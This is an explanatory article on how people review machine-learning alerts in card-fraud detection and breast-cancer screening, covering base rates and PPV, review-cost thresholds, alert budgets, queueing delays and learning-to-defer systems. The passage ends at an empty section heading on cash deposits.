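# How people review machine-learning alerts in fraud detection and medical screening

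## Classifier alerts and the people who review them

Banks, online shops and hospitals use classifiers to pick out the few cases that are probably fraudulent or diseased. A classifier is a model, trained on past cases, that sorts new ones into positive (probable fraud or disease) and negative. Often it raises an alert by marking a case as positive and passing it to a person, who judges whether the alert is right. This reviewer is an analyst in a fraud department, a clinician on a hospital ward and a reader in image screening. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) calls the task alert processing and gives medical diagnosis and fraud detection as examples. (SHAP is a technique for explaining a model's score.) The arithmetic is the same in both fields, but what happens once an alert reaches a person is much less similar.

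### Two alerts, from score to decision

When a customer pays an online shop by card, a model scores the payment before the shop accepts it. A higher score means a higher estimated risk of fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied a large merchant that uses two score thresholds. Software automatically approves payments below the lower threshold and declines those above the upper one. Payments in between fall in the review band and normally wait for an analyst. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), based on work with the same merchant, describes these as the payments the model is most uncertain about. Leaving such a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically is called deferral.

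The analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the buyer's approximate location, browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst then decides whether to let the payment through, reject it or escalate it. A more senior analyst investigates escalated cases further and may contact the customer to ask whether they made the purchase. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision, but it takes far more time.

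Investigators at the bank that issued the card review payments that have already been authorised, so they can usually stop only the next fraudulent one, whereas the shop's analyst can stop the payment under review. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which security checks at the payment terminal and simple hand-written rules decide whether a payment goes through. A further set of rules and a classifier then score the authorised payments. Investigators telephone the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones, label each payment genuine or fraudulent, and block any card that a thief has used.

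The medical case comes from Germany's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each woman's four X-ray images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where radiologists could choose to use an AI-supported viewer. The software scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious) and tags the clearly unsuspicious ones "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. About 1.5% of examinations score high enough to set a "safety net".

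The safety net shows an alert only after the reader has judged the images normal. The alert marks the suspicious region, and the reader accepts or rejects it. If either radiologist ends up finding the images suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the images still seem suspicious after the conference, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, and for a biopsy if those tests give reason for one.

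In the group of 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the viewer, readers saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of all the alerts were right. The true share could be higher, because nobody yet knows how many cancers are among the 1,156 alerts that readers rejected. Eisemann and colleagues leave that question to a follow-up of two to three years.

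### Why rare targets produce mostly false alerts

A confusion matrix groups a classifier's results into four cells by comparing them with the truth. A true positive is an alert on a fraud or a cancer. A false positive is an alert on a legitimate payment or a healthy patient. A false negative is a fraud or a cancer with no alert, and a true negative is a legitimate payment or a healthy patient with no alert.

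Two rates describe the classifier at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that it catches. Machine-learning papers call this recall, but in medical screening "recall" also means calling a patient back. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it wrongly flags. To know how far to trust an alert, a reviewer also needs the positive predictive value (PPV, or precision), which is the share of alerts that are correct. PPV depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is independent of the model.

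Bayes' rule connects them. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. Positive cases make up a share *b* of the total and the classifier flags *s* of them, so true alerts are a share *s* × *b* of all cases. Negative cases make up 1 − *b* and the classifier flags *f* of them, so false alerts are a share *f* × (1 − *b*). PPV is the true alerts divided by all alerts:

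PPV = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Take 100,000 cases and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed positives | Correctly passed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 20 | 98,901 | 7.4% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 200 | 98,010 | 44.7% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 93% of alerts are false, because 1% of the many harmless cases is far more than 80% of the few real ones. Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier in the upper row is right in about 98.98% of cases, which is lower than the roughly 99.9% that a program would achieve by never flagging anything.

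In the upper row, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% increases PPV only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to about 44%. For half the alerts to be right at this base rate, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 8 in every 10,000 harmless cases.

Real base rates fall both above and below the one in the upper row. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent, or 0.015%. For remote payments, mostly online purchases, the figure was 0.068%. At these rates, the example classifier would have a PPV of roughly 1% for all card payments and 5% for remote ones. In breast screening, Eisemann and colleagues report 6.2 diagnosed cancers per 1,000 women, which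 would give the same classifier a PPV of 33%.

Those alerts are hypothetical, though the base rates are real. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, a study of another breast-screening programme, gives enough figures to fill in the whole matrix. The software put 351 of 11,998 examinations in its highest risk category, including 75 of the 108 cancers that the programme found. If the top category counts as an alert, sensitivity was 69%, the false positive rate 2.3%, the base rate 0.9% and the PPV 21%, which means that the programme found no cancer in nearly four in five of the examinations with alerts.

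The share of true cases among alerts may still be much higher than the base rate, since the model has already filtered out most of the harmless cases. At the merchant Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, 15% of the payments in the review band were fraudulent. That is far more than in ordinary card traffic, but most of the payments analysts saw were still legitimate. Long exposure to mostly false alerts can also reduce the attention people give them, an effect known as alert fatigue.

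### Why a person decides, and what the person can do

If most alerts are false, acting on all of them automatically will mostly harm people who are innocent or healthy. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives figures for a system that scores examinations from 1 to 10. Recalling every woman with a score of 10, without adjusting the threshold, would mean recalling around 10% of those screened, two to four times the normal rate in the Norwegian programme. A reader who spends a minute or two dismissing a false alert spares a healthy woman a recall visit.

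Missing a real case and raising a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the cost of both errors for their merchant, partly by asking the analysts. When a fraud gets through, the shop loses the goods, refunds the money and pays a surcharge, and it may attract more fraudsters and penalties from the card processors. They put the total at three times the value of the payment. When the shop blocks an honest customer, they estimated a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future custom worth three times as much, for an expected cost of 0.8 times the payment. Nobody has an equally simple figure for medicine. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes a false positive as a burden on the woman and a drain on the clinic, and a false negative as a possible delay in diagnosis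 until the cancer appears between screening rounds or is found at a later stage in the next round.

People can also bring in context that the model lacks, though part of this advantage comes from reviewing a payment after later ones have arrived. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a card payment from a foreign country, which looks suspicious on its own but innocent once the next few payments come from the same place. Nguyen and colleagues gave a model the payments that followed the suspicious one, and it detected fraud better than a similar model that had only the earlier payments. A model still cannot use information that nobody has recorded, such as the cardholder's answer on the telephone.

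*FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card-fraud investigations with a language model, stresses that investigators must also document the evidence behind a finding and show a convincing chain of reasoning, whether they declare the payment fraudulent or legitimate. Law enforcement may want to see this documentation. Investigators can't justify a finding to a customer or a court with just a score of 0.93, but many systems now attach an explanation of why the model scored the case as it did.

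A reviewer can confirm an alert, dismiss it, escalate it or ask for more information. A dismissal is called an override, whether or not it is correct. The effect of each choice depends on the setting. The merchant's analyst can make the final decision to reject a payment. A mammogram reader who accepts a safety-net alert only sends the case to the consensus conference, and half the accepted alerts in the German study went no further than that. Asking for more information in fraud work means a telephone call that takes the bank a few minutes, while in screening it means recalling the patient, who then faces tests and an anxious wait.

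### An adversary and a patient

Fraudsters adapt to the controls meant to stop them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list changing criminal strategies among the main difficulties of the field, along with the shifting habits of ordinary customers. EBA (2025) reports that in Europe, strong customer authentication, which requires people to prove their identity in two independent ways, still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but fraud by manipulating the payer is growing. According to the EBA and ECB, the share of credit transfer fraud by value in which the criminal tricked the victim into sending the money rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. This ought to worry anyone who relies on a phone call to check a payment, since a deceived customer who is asked "did you make this payment?" will truthfully answer yes. Medical models can also go wrong when equipment or patients change, but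 nobody makes those changes to get past the reader.

Fraud detection and medical screening also differ in how quickly alerts are reviewed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the check during a card payment has to finish in about a hundred milliseconds, which is too fast for a human. Review afterwards takes from a few minutes to several days, depending on the alert's risk and on who is free. In the live system they measured, the bank had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards an hour after the first fraud, and 30% after a day. Breast screening depends on appointments, and in Germany examinations that find no cancer are typically complete within two weeks. On hospital wards, an alert may concern a patient who is getting worse by the hour, so the time available for review is closer to that in fraud detection than in screening.

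Finding out whether the classifier or the reviewer was right is hard in both fields, though for different reasons. Fraud investigators can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that all other payments stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them, which can take weeks, or until a set period passes and the bank counts them as genuine. Some of the payments counted as genuine are frauds that nobody noticed. Orders that the shop rejected are even harder to learn from, because no cardholder will dispute a payment that did not happen.

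In medicine, doctors confirm a positive case by examining biopsied tissue under a microscope, but negative cases are less certain. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* counts a case as negative if doctors found no malignancy or recommended no further tests. This is close to how banks assume a transaction is legitimate if no one reports it. The difference is that the woman normally comes back for another mammogram, and a missed cancer will eventually become apparent.

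### Errors, reviewer time and delay

Any way of organising this work trades off three quantities. A reviewer who dismisses a true alert or confirms a false one adds to one of the two kinds of error already described.

Reviewers spend most of their time on false alerts. If each review takes one minute, about what the merchant's analysts needed, the 1,079 alerts in the upper row of the worked example take 18 hours, of which 80 minutes go to real cases. Alerts also tend to take longer to review than other cases. Readers in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged ones, and 99 seconds on those that triggered the safety net.

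Fraud can continue while an alert waits for review. Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 90% of the accounts they examined had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud on the card, and thieves tend to use a stolen card several times in quick succession. Holding suspicious payments instead makes honest customers wait. New EU rules, summarised in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, will require the provider receiving a payment to freeze it if it looks suspicious, and someone will then have to decide when to release it. An investigator who telephones every cardholder will make fewer mistakes but get through fewer alerts, which gives thieves more time to use the cards still in the queue.

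## Choosing how many alerts to raise and who reviews them

### When a review is worth its cost

A bank can weigh the cost of errors against the cost of reviewers' time for each payment. Suppose a model estimates a probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank can either let the payment through or have an analyst check it first. If the bank lets it through, it loses nothing when the payment is legitimate and an amount *L* when it is fraudulent, so the average cost is *pL*.

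A review costs *r* in the analyst's time, whatever the outcome. The analyst recognises a fraud with probability *h* (the reviewer's own sensitivity, as opposed to the model's), so the bank still loses *L* on a share 1 − *h* of the frauds. The analyst also blocks an honest payment with probability *f*, which costs the bank *B* in lost business. The average cost of reviewing is therefore:

*r* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

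Review pays when this comes to less than *pL*. Rearranging gives the threshold that *p* has to exceed:

p* = (*r* + *fB*) / (*hL* + *fB*)

The numerator is the average cost of reviewing a payment that is certainly honest. The denominator is that cost plus *hL* − *r*, the net gain from reviewing a payment that is certainly fraudulent.

If a review costs €5, a fraud loses the bank €300, a wrongful block costs €60, and an analyst catches 70% of frauds but blocks 5% of honest payments, then reviewing a payment saves money on average when its chance of fraud is above 8/213, or about 3.8%. At a 10% chance of fraud, letting the payment through costs €30 on average and reviewing it costs €16.70. At 2%, letting it through costs €6 and reviewing it costs €9.74, so the bank does better not to review it.

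If the analyst's sensitivity halves to 35%, the threshold rises to 8/108, or about 7.4%, so a less attentive team should get fewer alerts. Reviewing a payment with a 5% chance of fraud saves the bank €2.65 with the attentive team but loses €2.60 with the inattentive one, because the analyst's time and the wrongful blocks cost the same while the team catches half as many frauds. A manager who sees the team missing frauds may want to lower the threshold, but that would add more reviews that lose money.

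The bank can also block a payment without review, which costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average. With the numbers above, review is cheaper than automatic blocking up to a fraud probability of about 35%, so the review band runs from 3.8% to 35%. With the inattentive team, the band narrows to between 7.4% and 21%. A bank with no analysts would block every payment whose fraud probability is above *B*/(*L* + *B*), or 17%.

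That last rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the costs a threshold implies. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, did this for a model that flags fraudulent applications for bank accounts. They had set the threshold at 5.1% to keep the false positive rate at 5%. That threshold implies that one missed fraud is as bad as about 19 wrongly rejected applicants, even if nobody at the bank would have agreed to that ratio.

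The formula works only if the score is a real probability, meaning that about four in a hundred payments scored at 4% turn out to be fraudulent. Many classifiers' raw scores do not have this property. The review threshold also depends on the possible loss, which varies from payment to payment. If the other costs stay the same, a possible loss of €3,000 justifies review at a 0.4% chance of fraud, while a possible loss of €30 justifies it only above 33%. A queue sorted by probability alone will therefore place some payments with small possible losses above others that are more worth reviewing.

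The same algebra applies in medicine, where *L* is the harm from a late diagnosis and *B* the harm from an unnecessary recall or biopsy. Even without agreed values for these, a hospital can decide how many alerts its staff can handle and set the alert threshold to match.

### Fixed alert budgets

Banks have a reason to work this way too. The formula assumes that a bank can buy more of an analyst's time at €5 a review, but the size of the team is fixed on any given day. Under an alert budget, analysts review the day's *k* highest-scoring cases, where *k* is the number the team can handle, and the score of the *k*th case becomes the threshold. The limit has to apply to each day, because a team with enough hours for the month can still get far too many alerts on one Monday.

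A limit on how many alerts a team can review changes what counts as a good model. Researchers often summarise a classifier by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC averages performance over every threshold, including those that would flag half of all customers, but a team with limited capacity reviews only the highest-scoring cases.

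Suppose a team can review 200 out of 100,000 payments, and 100 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. One model ranks 60 of the frauds in the top 200 and the other 40 at random among the rest, which gives it an AUC of about 0.80. A second model ranks all 100 frauds between 1,001st and 2,000th, which gives it an AUC of about 0.985. If the team reviews the top 200 payments, it will see 60 frauds with the first model and none with the second, despite the second model's higher AUC.

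*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, shows a milder version of the same reversal. Removing the receiving account's payment statistics from the model's inputs raised its AUC from 0.94 to 0.99, but reduced the share of victims' money that the system flagged or blocked in time from 88% to 43%, and the PPV of its alerts from 6.3% to 2.8%. Only 0.0056% of the simulated payments were fraudulent, so the AUC mostly reflected how the model ranked millions of harmless payments that no analyst would look at. PPV and sensitivity among the top *k* cases are more useful to a team that can review only a limited number of alerts.

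Budgets also have a weakness. A bank that never revises *k* will do worst during a wave of fraud, because *k* stays the same as fraud increases. Zeimarani and colleagues varied the fraud rate while keeping the budgets and the team fixed. At half the normal rate, the best rule lost 5% of the money at stake, compared with 12% at the normal rate. At five times the normal rate, no rule stopped more than 16% of the money before it left the victim's account.

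### Waiting time

A daily budget does not control when alerts arrive during the day, and they arrive unevenly. Utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the team's working time that incoming alerts would fill. Eight alerts an hour at six minutes each fill 48 minutes, so one analyst's utilisation would be 80%.

Queueing theory gives the average wait for a simple case: one analyst who takes alerts in order, alerts that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their mean (strictly, that follow an exponential distribution). An alert then waits, before anyone looks at it, for an average of:

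mean review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With six-minute reviews, the wait is 24 minutes at 80% utilisation and 114 minutes at 95%, so just one and a half more alerts an hour add an hour and a half to the wait. An analyst can clear a backlog only in otherwise idle time, which at 95% utilisation is three minutes an hour.

The figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waits would be half as long, though they would rise just as steeply. Sharing a queue shortens waits much more. If six analysts at 80% utilisation drew on one queue, an alert would wait less than three minutes on average. This counts against giving each analyst a separate queue, and against some of the routing methods described later in this section, which depend on matching alerts to particular people.

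The average wait also doesn't show how many alerts wait a long time. For the single analyst, about 29% of alerts wait more than half an hour at 80% utilisation, and about 74% do at 95%.

### A simulated team with a deadline

The paying bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Once released, the transfer settles within seconds and the bank cannot reverse it. In PixSim, a payment goes through if no analyst has decided before the hold ends. The central bank's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims in 2025.

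Zeimarani and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which payments to hold. One rule sent payments above a fixed score to analysts and automatically blocked those above a higher fixed score. Another never blocked payments automatically, but raised the cutoff for an alert as the queue grew. They set the volume of alerts so that six analysts could comfortably keep up, then reduced the number of analysts. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs for each team size. With no checks, victims lost 78% of the money.

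| Analysts | Money lost, fixed cutoffs | Money lost, cutoff rises with queue | Alerts expired, fixed cutoffs | Alerts expired, cutoff rises with queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13% | 22% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 22% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 24% | 59% | 3% |
| 3 | 34% | 32% | 77% | 12% |

With a full team, the fixed rule is clearly better because it blocks the most suspicious payments without using any analyst time. Its advantage disappears as the team shrinks, because it keeps sending alerts at the same rate to analysts who cannot review them all in time. Losing one of six analysts raises the share of expired alerts from 2% to 19%, because waiting times rise steeply as a team nears its capacity.

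Zeimarani and colleagues suspected that the queue-sensitive rule's apparent lead in the row for four analysts was a fluke. They specified a test in advance and ran it on ten new simulations, which did not confirm the lead. The evidence that the fixed rule loses its advantage when the team shrinks is much stronger, because halving the team from six analysts to three shifted the comparison away from the fixed rule in all twenty pairs of runs.

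Changing the analysts' shifts reduced expired alerts at the simulated bank without extra staff or a better model. When six analysts' worth of hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired, compared with 2% when the same hours were scheduled to follow the daily pattern of payments.

A queue-sensitive rule can also fail badly. The rule Zeimarani and colleagues tested could not raise its cutoff above 0.999. When they degraded the model so that many payments scored above that, the rule flagged all of them however long the queue became, and about 99% of the alerts expired. A variant with no fixed ceiling, which flagged a shrinking share of the highest scores, coped with the degraded model but did slightly worse with a good one.

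All these results depend on assumptions about the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues found no public data on how long a Pix review takes or how often it is right, so they assumed a median of six minutes. They also assumed that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers and 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the payment, and that they refuse 3% of legitimate payments. Different values would change the team size at which the two rules perform equally well. The simulation also has every Brazilian bank adopt the same rule at once, which makes the losses look smaller than a single bank could expect. These assumptions affect the percentages in the table, but a fixed stream of alerts would overwhelm a shrinking team regardless.

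### Deferring when the model is unsure

So far we have assumed that any analyst could take any alert and that the score alone determined which cases a person saw. Researchers who study deferral ask instead whether the model or the person should decide a given case.

The oldest method, rejection learning, dates from the 1950s. As with the online shop's review band, a person gets only the cases on which the model is not confident. Confidence usually means the distance between the model's score and the decision threshold, but disagreement between two models, such as a classifier and a language model, can also indicate low confidence.

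*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared four ways of checking chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Physicians alone were right in 80.8% of cases and the model alone in 84.7%. When the physician went first and turned to the model if unsure, accuracy was 82.4%. When the model went first and deferred to the physician if unsure, accuracy was 86.9%, and the model could decide up to 79% of the cases by itself. The model-first arrangement's advantage over physicians alone is fairly convincing, but its advantage over the model alone is two percentage points with widely overlapping confidence intervals, so the physicians may have added nothing to accuracy.

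### Deferring to whoever is likelier to be right

Rejection learning doesn't account for how accurate the reviewer is. If the model is unsure about a payment because the details are ambiguous, an analyst looking at the same details may do no better. The analyst's time might be better spent on a case where the model is fairly sure but people are nearly always right.

Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how likely the model and the person each are to judge a case correctly, and gives the case to whichever is more likely to be right. If the model is 60% sure about a payment and analysts get such payments right 55% of the time, learning to defer leaves the case with the model, whereas rejection learning would probably defer it. If the model is 90% sure about another payment, but analysts are right 97% of the time because they recognise a pattern that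 the model lacks data on, the case goes to an analyst.

In the original version, the classifier is trained together with the component that chooses whether the classifier or a person decides each case. Training penalises the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest, and sometimes adds a penalty for each case sent to the person. The classifier can then specialise in the cases it will decide.

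A refinement of learning to defer for medical diagnosis also takes the model's uncertainty into account. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, tried it on X-rays of patients with possible pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The refined version sent 36% of patients to a human expert, compared with 69% for ordinary learning to defer. Both had an F1 score (which combines PPV and sensitivity) of 0.96. If that held up in a clinic, the refinement would nearly halve the experts' work without lowering the F1 score.

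Fraud teams have had good reasons not to adopt learning to defer as it stands. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains them using the example of an online shop. The method requires a human judgment on every case in the training data, but the shop's analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, and those are the hard ones. If there are several analysts, it requires a judgment from each of them on every case. A team of ten would get through only a tenth as many alerts if everyone reviewed the same ones. The training data must also record whether each purchase was fraudulent, which the shop never learns for orders it rejects.

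Training the two parts together causes another problem. A classifier that has specialised in the easy cases is of little use on the ones it hands over, so analysts lose a score they would normally see. If the analysts are off sick, the classifier has to decide the cases it never learned to classify.

The method also doesn't account for how many cases an analyst can review in a day. If one analyst is better than the model and all the other analysts on every kind of case, it assigns every case to that person.

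### Sharing alerts among a team

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) tried to fix several of these problems at once with a system called DeCCaF. Most of the group work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. DeCCaF trains or runs its three components separately.

An ordinary classifier estimates the probability that each alert is a real fraud. A second model estimates the probability that a given analyst would judge a given alert correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past alert, which fraud departments already have on record. It covers the whole team, so data on one analyst can inform its estimates for another. Both models give more weight to the more expensive kind of error.

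The last component is a constraint-programming solver, a program that searches for the best solution that satisfies a set of rules. It takes a batch of alerts, such as a day's worth, and assigns each one to exactly one decision-maker (the classifier or an analyst) without exceeding any analyst's quota for that day. The solver looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, weighted by cost. Only this stage uses the quotas, so a manager can change them when someone is on holiday without retraining anything.

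A small example shows why a batch of alerts has to be assigned together. Ana and Ben can each take one alert. On the first alert, Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben 90%. On the second, Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 60%. A system that assigns the alerts in order gives the first to Ana, since she is better at it, and leaves the second to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises this to 1.80. The best analyst should get the alerts on which colleagues would do worst, because colleagues can handle the easier ones almost as well.

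Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. One model raised the alerts, and DeCCaF divided them equally among a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. They ran 25 variations of each of six scenarios, which combined two alert volumes with three weightings of false rejections against missed frauds.

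They report that DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The comparison is probably with an older form of learning to defer, which they had adapted to respect quotas, because their costs for each scenario show an average gap of about 9% between the two methods. Costs are measured in units of one missed fraud. In the central scenario with fewer alerts, the average cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with the older method, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random and 4.58 when the classifier decided everything. About half of the reduction from 4.58 to 3.40 came from involving analysts, even with random assignment, and the rest came from choosing well who decided each alert.

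In one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. A missed fraud there cost about 88 times as much as a false rejection, so the synthetic analysts rejected enough applications to miss fewer than 3% of the frauds. The model of the analysts' errors therefore had very few missed frauds to learn from, and at this cost ratio it ranked their decisions worse than chance.

The same researchers' FiFAR dataset gives a less favourable picture of this kind of modelling. They built it because suitable real data is scarce. The two suitable public datasets they knew of held 4,374 chest X-rays and 1,471 tweets, with each item judged by several people. FiFAR uses the same artificial bank-account applications and adds decisions by 50 synthetic analysts, with limits on how many cases each can take in a given period. Some of the analysts rely heavily on the model's score, some look at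 only a few details, and some are biased against older applicants.

Alves and colleagues tested simple rejection learning on this dataset. The system declined the top 5% of applications by score, assigned the next ones to analysts at random until their quotas ran out, and accepted the rest. They compared this with two methods that modelled each analyst's errors before assigning cases. With the full mix of analysts, random assignment had the lowest total cost in every setting, at around 755 compared with about 780 for the other two methods and 918 for the model alone. Modelling the analysts helped mainly in teams made up entirely of one of the simpler types of analyst.

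Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors reliably. Team size may also matter, because DeCCaF had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst, and dividing a similar stream of alerts among 50 people would leave far fewer for each. A department with a large team or high staff turnover should probably start with random assignment and not expect more elaborate methods to help much until it has a long record for each person.

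If routing by skill sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, their error rate goes up, and a manager who compares error rates will underrate that analyst. Alves and colleagues recommend occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data on how each analyst's judgment has changed.

### Reviewers who tire and adapt

The synthetic analysts' judgment does not change. The researchers simulate each analyst by taking the true answer for each case and flipping it with a probability that depends on the details of the application and the model's score. A simulated analyst is as reliable on the last alert of the day as on the first, and it does not become careless after a week of false alarms or trust the system more because the easy cases are handled elsewhere. The 8.4% saving with such a team is therefore weak evidence of how large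 the saving would be with people, and Alves and colleagues state that a real system would need data from real experts.

Reviewers' performance can change over a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an earlier study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so the share of healthy cases they wrongly flagged rose by 11 percentage points. Nobody has shown that fraud analysts decline in the same way. If they did, and *f* in the worked example rose by the same amount, from 5% to 16%, the threshold for review would rise from 3.8% to 6.6%.

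Two recent methods try to account for changes in a reviewer's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a person's accuracy as a function of how much work they have already done. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right and defers to them less often when they have been making mistakes, without assuming any particular pattern of decline. In tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hateful posts, it was more accurate overall than learning to defer with a fixed model of the person.

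The people in those tests were simulated too, although for the photographs Mou and colleagues based the rise and fall in accuracy on data from real annotators. A larger difficulty is that the system needs feedback soon after each decision on whether the person was right. Mou and colleagues tested delayed and missing feedback, but in practice the correct answer can take weeks to learn in fraud work and years in screening, long after a reviewer's spell of tiredness has passed. A bank could get round this by adding old cases with known answers to the queue, though reviewing them would take some analyst time.

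None of these methods deals with adaptation, which is when people change how they work because of the routing. Simulations cannot show it because simulated reviewers do only what the researchers programmed them to do.

### Deferral in medicine

CoDoC, the best-known medical system of this kind, uses the judgments of real clinicians, but only past ones. Google DeepMind and Google Research published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic model. To set it up, a hospital needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC learns from these whether the model or the clinicians are more reliable at each score. Because it never has to retrain the classifier, it avoids one of the obstacles that Leitão and colleagues describe.

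Google DeepMind (2023) reports one example in which CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms, compared with the normal practice of two readers and an arbitrator. The rate of missed cancers stayed the same, and clinicians had 66% less work. Results for tuberculosis were weaker. CoDoC cut false positives by 5–15% with only three of the five commercial models tested.

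Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The clinicians gave their opinions during routine work, before any cases were routed, and the calculation assumes that they would have given the same opinions under CoDoC. Using real opinions is an improvement on using synthetic analysts, whose mistakes researchers make up. But a radiologist who receives only the third of cases that a machine could not settle sees a higher proportion of cancers and fewer easy negatives, and may read differently as a result.

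Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74–92%. Deferral needs the model and the reviewers to have different strengths, and here the radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at recognising the early stages.

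Radiologists have worked under simpler routing rules in live screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images. In another prospective study, software cleared the low-risk mammograms by itself and radiologists read the rest, about a third of the total. They found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Both rules use the risk in the images and ignore which radiologist is on duty and how accurately that radiologist reads mammograms.

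## How fraud and money-laundering analysts work through alerts

### A suspicious order

Amarasinghe and colleagues, of Feedzai and Carnegie Mellon University, studied an online merchant where most payments never reach a person. A model scores each payment from 0 to 1000. Software automatically approves those below 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts decide the ones in between. Rules specific to this merchant also send analysts 6.2% of payments whose scores fall outside that range.

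The study does not give the review band's share of payments, but it must be between 8.5% and 14.7%, depending on whether the automatic shares include payments that the rules flagged. The rules send another 6.2% to review, so people review roughly 15% to 21% of payments. The data covered 231,362 payments over eight weeks in 2019. If those were all the merchant's payments, its three analysts together had about 600 to 860 to review each day.

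Suppose an order for $400 headphones scores 560. The billing address matches the card, but the parcel is going to another city and the buyer is using a new device. The analyst opens the order and uses the account's history to try to understand the customer. If earlier orders went to the same city, the analyst will probably approve this one. If the account was inactive for a year and then placed three orders this morning, the analyst is more likely to reject it. If the history doesn't settle the question, the analyst escalates the order. The analyst records the decision by pressing one of three buttons.

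With the model's score on screen, the merchant's analysts took an average of 51 seconds per payment. That average appears to include ten minutes for every escalated payment. If so, the first analyst spent just under 40 seconds per payment, which fits the earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, where analysts could not escalate and took about 45 seconds.

The criteria for a good decision change from week to week. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that managers often give them new priorities, and that the expected pace may change around Black Friday. Some analysts specialise in expensive orders or in one region. The fraud analysts also get periodic feedback on payments they misjudged, while money-laundering analysts get very little feedback.

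### A series of cash deposits

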